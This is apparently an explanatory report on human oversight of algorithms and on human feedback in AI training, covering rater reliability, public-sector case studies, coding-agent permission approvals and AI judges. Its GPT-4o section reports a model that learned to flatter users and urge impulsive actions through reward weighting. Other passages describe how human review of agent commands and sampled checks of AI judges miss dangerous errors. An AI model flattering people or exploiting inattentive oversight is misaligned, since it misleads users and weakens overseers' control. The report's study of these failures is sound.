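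The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the data towards leniency, which averaging would not fix. But their measure has a weakness, because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 100 to anything that mentions self-harm looks very consistent, while a more careful rater who gives 10 to a request for help with prevention and 100 to a request for methods looks inconsistent. Some of the link between consistency and severity could therefore come from raters who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

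Their practical advice, which does not depend on that measure, is that a developer can show raters 5 to 8 per cent of their items a second time and see whether the answers match. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. This check would expose the rater of the greeting, but not someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while a colleague takes it to mean "kind", because both would answer consistently.

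### Experts who disagree

Hiring experts does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes, then separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and risk of harm.

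Only about 27 per cent of the variation in the three psychiatrists' scores reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. On the researchers' scale, any figure below 0.40 counts as poor agreement, and this one was 0.27. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to 0.53, which counts as fair. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

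The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer was clear enough about the AI's limits. One gave 92 per cent of answers a 2, because hardly any said outright that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When this second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2, so their average was usually a 3, which matched neither psychiatrist's judgment.

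Jafari and colleagues consider such differences irreducible because they reflect coherent clinical philosophies. That claim seems too strong for this quality. If a developer decided whether an explicit reminder is necessary and wrote that into the instructions, the two psychiatrists would probably agree much more. In Coyne's terms, though, they would then be extending the developer's judgement and no longer supplying independent evidence.

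The agreement figure also makes the ratings look further apart than they were. Scores typically differed from the three-person average by only about half a point, and this kind of statistic is low when most answers are of similar quality. It also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist always scored half a point lower than another, both would still prefer the same answer in a pair, and choosing between two answers is what raters usually do in RLHF. This doesn't apply to the psychiatrist who gave almost everything a 2, because those scores hardly rank the answers.

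### When ratings hold up, and how to weight them

Ghafouri and colleagues say ratings are trustworthy when raters understand the criterion in the same way, have stable views on it, and do a task that records those views without distorting them. They think many RLHF comparisons meet these conditions, particularly when one answer is clearly better. The emissions experiment fits this, since most people caught a misspelt number without special knowledge. For the CV assistant, raters would probably agree that a summary with the wrong profession is worse than one with the right profession, but they would agree less about how a summary should describe a career gap.

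In standard training, a three-to-two split among five raters is usually treated the same as a unanimous vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more weight to reliable raters and to pairs of outputs on which reliable raters agree.

The method first estimates from the votes which answer in each pair the raters probably preferred, then scores each rater's reliability by how often they chose that answer. It re-estimates the preferred answers with more weight on the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. A pair then counts for more in training if reliable raters agree on it. With five equally reliable raters and the paper's standard setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two pair gets 0.51, which is still more than half as much.

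Huang and colleagues added this to three existing training methods, with two language models and two data sets. Scores on standard chatbot benchmarks rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and fell slightly in the other four. The largest gains came with a training method that had performed very badly on one of the data sets. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. One data set did not identify its raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a substitute. The benchmarks measure how often a model's answers win against another model's, not whether they are true.

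The method also depends on the majority usually being right, because it measures reliability by agreement with other raters. In the emissions experiment, 69 per cent of people accepted figures that broke the definitions. On such items, the method would tend to rate the minority who caught the errors as less reliable. It would also rate the strict psychiatrist as unreliable. Checking raters against a few items with known answers would avoid this, but only for the kinds of question that have known answers.

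### How these tasks differ from commercial rating

Most of these experiments asked people whether an output was correct and compared their judgements with a known answer. Commercial raters often compare two open-ended answers, and neither may be simply right. This can be easier than judging correctness, because a rater may see that one summary is better without knowing whether either is fully accurate. It can also be vaguer, as the ratings of greetings and role models suggest. Beck and colleagues' participants did a common kind of real labelling work, but they labelled figures in tables rather than choosing between two answers.

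Most of these experiments were short, like those on overseers. Beck and colleagues warn that the burden of making corrections might affect raters more as a task goes on. But with experience, raters may learn which mistakes a model tends to make. Developers can also train raters, answer their questions and drop those who do badly, whereas most participants in the online experiments had only a tutorial.

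Three minutes is a severe time limit for a passage of 3,700 words, but Wen and colleagues note that the anonymous users whose feedback developers collect online may spend only a minute on a judgement. Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, paid for twenty minutes of research on every comparison, which few developers would do.

The models were mostly small or old, and raters may catch a smaller share of a better model's mistakes, as in the worked example of hidden errors. For code, a developer can replace raters with tests and reward the model when its program passes all of them, but no such test exists for a career summary or an answer to someone in distress.

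The error rate of a model can also differ from that of the raters who help to train it. If a quarter of the raters' choices between two answers are wrong at random, the reward model can still learn which kinds of answer are better, because right choices outnumber wrong ones three to one. But if the wrong choices all favour the same fault, the reward model may learn to reward that fault.

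## Records of human review in deployed systems

Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than 4 per cent of the categories that software assigned to unemployed people. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rejected about a third of their risk tool's strongest recommendations. These people were doing their ordinary jobs, so their decisions are better evidence of what overseers do at work than experiments are. But an organisation's records rarely include the right answer, which makes it hard to tell good reviewing from bad.

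### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to divide unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile II could apply for a wide range of help, including training and subsidised work, while people in profile III could get almost none. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that 65 per cent of unemployed people were in profile II, 33 per cent in profile III and 2 per cent in profile I, whose members mainly got help finding vacancies.

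The program scored the answers to 24 questions, most of which a clerk filled in during an interview. The clerk then accepted or changed the resulting profile, and had to give a reason only for changing it.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks were reluctant to overrule the program even though they were critical of it, so excessive trust cannot fully explain why they changed so few profiles. The study points instead to the policy and to how job centres worked, including electronic surveillance and working conditions.

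The 4 per cent figure also leaves out some disagreement. Niklas describes clerks who treated the computer's decision as final, others who used the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and others who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Some clerks influenced the result through the answers they entered. A hypothetical clerk who did this for 100 people out of 1,000 and openly changed the profiles of 35 others would have an official override rate of 3.5 per cent, but would have altered 13.5 per cent of the outcomes. Changes made through the answers may help people whom the program profiles wrongly, but they leave no reasons on record for anyone to check later.

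The formula had a more basic problem that careful clerks could not have fixed, because they could correct a person's profile but not change the targets used to design the formula. The law required profiles to suit people's individual needs, but the labour ministry tested versions of the formula on pilot data until the split between the three profiles was as close as possible to 20–60–20 percent. (The shares that Niklas reports are far from that target.) The ministry later changed the target to 15–70–15 and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of unemployed people.

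Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation rather than a statute specified the personal data it used. The government withdrew the scheme the next year. The Tribunal did not decide whether the clerks' review was adequate.

*How Context Matters*, also about the Polish program, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how well frontline staff can oversee a system. Article 14 of the AI Act mainly regulates the technology, and Article 26 leaves much of the organisation to the employer.

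### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. Staff use the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to investigate. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, but staff can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

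The tool then showed some wrong scores because a technical fault made the database return zeros for values that were not zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Its data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share that staff investigated |
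|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Calls shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other calls shown a score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Staff paid some attention to the tool. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated 58 per cent before the tool's introduction and 71 per cent afterwards. They also compensated well for scores that were too low. Among investigated calls in the 11–15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

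Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They still investigated more than half of the calls that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. For scores below the highest, they showed no strong tendency to discount inflated ones.

The results also do not show that staff noticed the errors. Someone who judged each call on its own facts, without looking at the score, would also investigate more of the calls whose scores were too low. Staff seem to have protected some children without recognising the fault in the tool. These are different abilities under Article 14, which requires that an overseer be able to detect anomalies as well as override a single output.

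De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff could hear the allegation and look up the correct facts in the county's records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired after its introduction might do worse. The tool also gave no explanation of its scores. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have led staff not to check the original records. The study examined past decisions, so it cannot separate these influences. It also defines an error as a departure from the tool's correct score, which may have been a poor guide to the child's situation.

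### Reviews that were nominal

Human review was much less thorough at the health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's software flagged claims for tests that the company did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

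Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said that the process helped it pay for routine, low-cost tests faster. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so patients did not get a real human judgement of their individual cases. The review time alone does not show how many denials were wrong, because many may have followed the policy correctly.

Courts have found cases harder to decide when more people were involved in the decision under challenge. Several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud argued that software had made the decisions. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation that specialist staff investigated such cases and that two of them had to agree on a dismissal. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic.

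EU guidance supports the appeal court's approach. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that the guidance requires a company to ensure that oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". A rule that two people must agree only sets a procedure, and a company could satisfy it with two people who both approve whatever the software proposes.

### Permission requests in coding agents

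Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the company's own agent:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject when the agent presents one for approval | 39% |
| Users who have bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
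| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so they support its own product decision.

New users of AI agents approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic study. After about 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 per cent. Interruptions also become more common with experience, rising from 5 to 9 per cent.

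### What would explain a low override rate

The 3 per cent rejection rate for the agent's commands could mean that users read every command and nearly all were safe, or that users clicked "approve" out of habit. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to refuse the agent something, but they may refuse plans because they want different software, which has little to do with safety.

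To test competing explanations for why people approve requests, Anthropic used a planted error, a method consistent with signal detection theory. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In this test, people mostly approved because they were not checking properly.

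The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 per cent. However, the testers worked in an environment made for the study, and people with their own files at risk might read more carefully.

An organisation that cannot plant errors can have someone else review a random sample of approved cases. Suppose the recruiter correctly overrides 30 of the CV assistant's 1,000 assessments, and a second reviewer examines 200 of the 970 approvals.

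| | Good system | Inattentive recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors in the sample of 200 approvals | 2 | 40 |
| Estimated errors among all 970 approvals | About 10 | About 194 |
| Estimated share of errors the recruiter caught | 76% | 13% |

The second reviewer should not know the assistant's assessment or the recruiter's decision, or they may defer to the same mistake. They also need information that the assistant did not supply, such as the full CV.

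Other records help less on their own but can reveal particular problems. Review times can show that approvals were too fast for anyone to have read the case, as at Cigna. Logs of changed answers would have shown some of the Polish clerks' hidden overrides. As in Allegheny County, a technical fault can also serve as an accidental test if the organisation saves the output staff saw and can later calculate the correct one.

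### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the human part harder. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. An operator who mostly watches a machine gets little practice at running it and knows less about what is happening. When the machine fails, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions, which require more skill than normal operation.

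In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The system controlling engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check their engine readings for several minutes. When the autopilot switched off, they could no longer recover the plane. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and warn that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skills needed to oversee it.

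A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, offers a partial test. Four medical centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths during the examination, but doctors still performed many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in unaided examinations during the three months before the centres introduced the AI and the three months after.

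| Colonoscopies without AI | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

Bainbridge's argument predicts such a drop, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop is also striking because the doctors were experienced. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as busier doctors or fewer adenomas among the later patients. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which accounts for only some of the possible differences. They had no similar centres without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

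The examinations with AI are a further reason for caution, because doctors using it found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before AI was introduced. Trials have generally found that such tools increase detection, so something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate in both groups, or the doctors' skills may have declined so much that the AI could not make up the difference.

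If AI did cause the drop, doctors may have lost skill, or they may have paid less attention without an aid they had grown used to. A loss of attention might be easier to reverse. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is related to oversight but differs from noticing what an AI has missed.

Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly control the system by hand or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A recruiter could similarly stay in practice by judging some applications each week without the assistant.

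### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies require.

| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything |
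| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | People are bad at judging when to override |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines it precisely, and its usual components often fail to improve decisions |

Some of his evidence comes from practice. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk assessments, typically to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

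There is strong evidence that judges treated people unequally, but weaker evidence that each override was a mistake. A judge may have information that the tool lacks, and the tool's recommendation is not necessarily correct. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors, but he thinks most of the evidence points the other way.

His other objection is that oversight requirements can lead people to accept a bad system. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing partly because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County's human services department wrote that its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. If the people overseeing a system cannot correct it, such assurances discourage scrutiny of the system, and the agency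 can blame a frontline worker when something goes wrong.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, does not suit the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even if a person reviews every output. The agency would then publish this explanation and evidence, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

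The Polish program supports this proposal. Public review of the formula could have revealed the target shares, which no clerk could have corrected case by case. But the ministry changed the targets after the program was in use, so a single approval at the start would not have been enough. Public review could also become a formality, particularly if few people understand the documents or have time to read them.

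### The case for better-designed oversight

De-Arteaga and colleagues are more hopeful about human review, based on evidence from Allegheny County. Staff there were free to contradict the tool, and they reduced the harm from a fault that nobody had planned for. Approval before adoption would not have caught the fault, because it appeared only once the tool ran on live data. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should keep people in the process and improve their ability to find and correct mistakes.

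Htin also thinks oversight can work only if the law requires organisations to design for it. He would treat a company as negligent if it assigned someone to oversee a high-risk system without adapting the work to human abilities. For example, a sentencing tool could require judges to enter their reasoning before seeing the risk score, then prompt them to reconcile any difference. A hospital would have to train doctors in simulations of the AI's failures as well as its normal use.

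These measures answer some of Green's objections, but Htin makes a legal argument and does not test them. Deciding first did not stop the dermatologists from giving up correct answers, so a court that accepted a design feature as proof of care could repeat the problem with checklists. Htin's other aim has more support. After the fatal 2018 crash, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. Duties on developers and deployers would make it harder to put most of the blame on the person at the controls.

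An article in The Parliament Magazine takes a position between these views. It notes that human drivers have successfully taken over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations, but argues that lawmakers should not assume oversight can work in every application. Green would also allow human oversight where an agency has evidence that it works. He and the defenders of oversight therefore disagree mainly about what an organisation should do while that evidence is missing. Green would have it wait for the evidence, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues worry more about a faulty tool running with nobody able to overrule it.

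## What is known about raters' work and its effect on released models

There is much less public information about raters' work than about what overseers did in job centres, courts and a child-welfare hotline, because developers keep the ratings private and often hire raters through other companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from raters who spoke to reporters or joined a union, and from the few facts developers publish.

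### Who raters are and how they work

One of the best-documented groups of raters works in the United States for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that rates answers for Google's AI products, including Gemini. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic had about 1,800 of these workers in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May. A union organiser estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, but Google does not publish the number.

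The raters grade and rewrite AI answers, and some draft detailed instructions for training. Generalists start at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or doctorate, get $20 or more for similar work. People hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. Pay elsewhere has been lower. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reported that contractors reviewing Google's Bard chatbot in 2023 earned as little as $14 an hour. Time found that OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive content.

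The Guardian reported in September 2025 that one GlobalLogic rater had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had twenty minutes per question and still did no better than someone who accepted every AI answer unread. Ten minutes is therefore probably too short for a hard factual question, though it may be plenty for judging tone.

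In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had told raters to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. If so, some of this work measures models rather than training them. But Fraizer describes GlobalLogic staff whose instructions train Google's products, and one who works on training an AI to filter out hateful and violent content.

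Raters can use a chatbot to do their work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33 and 46 per cent of workers on an online marketplace had used a language model for a summarising task. The rate among commercial raters could be much lower, because a chatbot saves less effort in picking the better of two summaries than in writing one. When raters do use a chatbot, the developer unknowingly gets AI feedback instead of the human feedback it paid for.

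In January 2025, union members at GlobalLogic used the company's social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned using those channels during working hours. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters and had helped distribute the survey, complained to Hitachi and was fired soon afterwards. "When we advocate for better conditions", he told Fortune (2025), "we're intimidated or fired." GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said that Hitachi was responsible for its own employees. Levario filed a complaint with the US labour board, which could not act at the time because it had too few members.

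The order of events doesn't prove why GlobalLogic fired him, and the dispute was about pay and conditions, not how Gemini should behave. Still, a rater who has seen this happen has little reason to tell a manager that the instructions tell raters to give high scores to the wrong answers.

GlobalLogic also barred content moderators from asking one another too many questions, while expecting 97 per cent accuracy. Keeping raters apart can be useful because independent judgements contain more information than copied ones. But as with InstructGPT's screening test, a moderator who answers correctly can miss the target if the reference answers are wrong.

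These reports are biased toward dissatisfied raters, because satisfied ones seldom contact journalists or start union campaigns. The reports also contain little information about raters whom developers employ directly.

### The same conditions an overseer must have

Under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk AI systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. This duty does not extend to raters, so a developer that falls short on every row of the table below would not breach the article.

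| What an overseer must have | What is known about raters |
|---|---|
| Competence | Super raters usually have advanced degrees, but GlobalLogic reportedly had raters judge prompts outside their field |
| Training | InstructGPT's raters had written instructions and could ask researchers about hard cases; GlobalLogic limited the questions moderators could ask each other |
| Authority | Raters grade and rewrite answers, and some draft instructions; no report describes a rater who could stop a release |
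| Support | Short time limits and little job security; one rater received a waiver warning that the work could harm her mental health |

Raters come closest to the standard on competence. A super rater with a doctorate in chemistry may be better qualified to judge an answer about chemistry than many overseers are to judge the systems they supervise. Raters fall furthest short on authority, but a developer could defend this gap on the grounds that a model any one of 1,400 people could veto would never be released. The gap in support is harder to justify, because time pressure makes raters' work harder and their judgement less useful to the developer.

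### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 kinds of information they could make public. Three concern human-made data: its main sources, the instructions given to the people who produce it, and those people's pay, location and labour protections.

IBM earned all three points and OpenAI earned none. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which runs the Index, records "Not disclosed" for each, although OpenAI says that "human trainers" supply some of its data. Developers averaged 31 per cent on the wider group of twelve items about how they acquire data, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero.

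A developer can earn the point on labour practices without telling the public much. Stating that it doesn't know the practices is enough, because Wan and colleagues also want to find out what information developers lack. A company that disclosed very low wages would also earn the point, so a point doesn't show that conditions are good.

The system cards and reports that accompany models mention raters briefly. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says the data it used after the first stage of training included "human preference" data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors". The later card for Claude Opus 4.8 adds a commitment to work only with platforms that share Anthropic's belief in fair and ethical pay. A passage of that card reproduced by ConductAtlas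 mentions wellness standards in Anthropic's procurement contracts, but not what raters earn or how long they may spend on an answer.

Disclosure has also declined in some cases. Meta published its instructions for creating data for an earlier model but not for Llama 4. The average score across the whole Index fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, but the two averages are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the items and made others stricter.

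Google says it withholds details about training data because they could help someone poison it, and Anthropic gave a standard answer about protecting competitive advantages for 27 of the 100 items. The risk of poisoning is some reason not to name the companies that supply raters, but a much weaker reason to withhold an hourly wage, a typical time per item or how often two raters agree. Leaving out the agreement rate is particularly telling because a developer needs it to judge its own data. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers which found that most left such figures out of their methods sections.

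### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how feedback changed a released model.

OpenAI trains such models with several weighted reward signals at once. These measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the company's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

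OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can answer frankly or flatteringly.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Users' clicks | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights of 70 and 30 per cent | 0.76 | 0.55 |
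| Total with weights of 50 and 50 per cent | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The scores each signal gives the two answers have not changed. The model learns to flatter once the main signal's weight falls below about 54 per cent, so a modest change in the weighting can reverse what training rewards.

According to OpenAI, the resulting model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

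In OpenAI's usual checks before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. However, OpenAI's trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks by flattering users would also do well in such a trial.

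Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good quantitative results and the unease of a few testers. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, a problem that earlier user feedback had helped to cause. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

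OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, value hands-on testing more, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account could show whether these commitments worked.

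Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, disagreed with part of the diagnosis. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". He understood the April update to be the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. OpenAI's shorter account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of how it normally teaches its models, so it is unclear how much of the practice was new.

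The incident shows that a change in feedback can make a widely used model worse in a way that standard tests miss. It is unclear how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not publish results from training with and without the new reward. The clicks also came from ordinary users with no instructions. Paid raters told to penalise flattery might have pushed the model the other way. The main signal that had been keeping flattery down may have come partly from such raters, but OpenAI does not say whether it did.

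Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude that makes the explanation more plausible. In some conversations, users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. A rating reflects how a conversation felt when it ended, and the user may not yet know whether the advice was any good.

### How much feedback is still human in late 2026

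The major developers do not publish what share of their training feedback comes from people, so outsiders cannot give a percentage for late 2026. Their documents do show where AI models and programs have replaced people as the source of feedback.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example of training on AI feedback, Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles and had a model judge which of two answers was less harmful according to one of them. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI judgements about harm and from 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness. AI feedback made up about 57 per cent of the comparisons, including all of those about harm.

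When Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI says in its account of GPT-4o that the sample answers it trains on come from "humans or existing models". Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes rewards that a program can verify, rewards that a model generates, and the use of Gemini to help control the quality of training data.

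The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. To train the model to reason, DeepSeek checked its final answers to mathematics problems and ran its code against tests. DeepSeek still used reward models based on preferences for general helpfulness and harmlessness, which have no such check.

In InstructGPT, raters already judged only a sample of answers, and a reward model scored the rest. But the reward model, or the AI judge that replaces it, may now be trained on another model's ratings instead of raters' choices.

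People still do a lot of the work. Anthropic's recent system cards describe outside workers who choose between answers and try to make models misbehave. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates the scale. At 50 chats a day each, more than 10,000 people would need a year to produce that many. But the figure counts chats, not ratings, and some contractors may have used software to produce many of them.

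Human work has probably shifted towards tasks where one judgement affects many others. Editing one sentence in a constitution can change how an AI judge decides millions of comparisons. Experts can also have a large effect, because about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised field, according to work cited by Jafari and colleagues. With so few examples, disagreements between their three psychiatrists could visibly shape a mental health chatbot.

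People also check AI judges, usually by comparing a sample of the verdicts with human ones. This measures average quality fairly well but can miss rare mistakes. Suppose an AI judge makes a million comparisons and experts review a random 1,000 of them. If they find 20 mistakes, the judge's error rate is about 2 per cent, and very likely between 1 and 3 per cent. But if the judge makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 10,000 comparisons, or about 100 times in total, there is a 90 per cent chance that the experts' sample contains no examples of it.

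A developer that says its training is under human supervision may mean that people wrote the principles, checked a sample, or judged the answers. In late 2026 the first two are plausible for most large developers, but people judge the answers for only part of the feedback, and outsiders cannot find out which part. Replacing raters with AI judges does not necessarily make training worse, because an AI judge doesn't get tired and can apply a rule the same way each time. But it can also repeat one misunderstanding of a rule in every comparison, whereas a thousand raters would misunderstand it in different ways.

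### Evidence that human feedback works

The failures above are easier to see than the successes, because people who use chatbots today rarely encounter a model without such training. The clearest comparison is still in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which tested GPT-3, a raw language model, against versions trained on the work of about 40 contractors.

| Test | Result for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
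| Which answer people prefer, with models of the same size | InstructGPT's, 85 per cent of the time |
| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising a text | 21 per cent of answers, against 41 per cent for GPT-3 |
| Toxic answers when told to be respectful | About 25 per cent fewer than GPT-3 |
| Bias on two standard tests | No significant improvement |

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so training on human judgement improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did.

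The preference results are partly circular, because the contractors' ratings trained InstructGPT to give the kind of answer people like, and the results measure how often people prefer its answers. OpenAI's researchers partly addressed this objection by testing the model with other contractors, who had produced no training data and preferred InstructGPT about as often. The objection applies less to the figure for made-up information, because a reader can check a summary against its source.

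Some of the improvement came from the first stage of training, on sample answers that people had written. That part is a benefit of human work, but not of RLHF. The full method still beat a version trained only on the first stage. Constitutional AI makes credit even harder to assign, because it made models less harmful without any human comparisons about harm.

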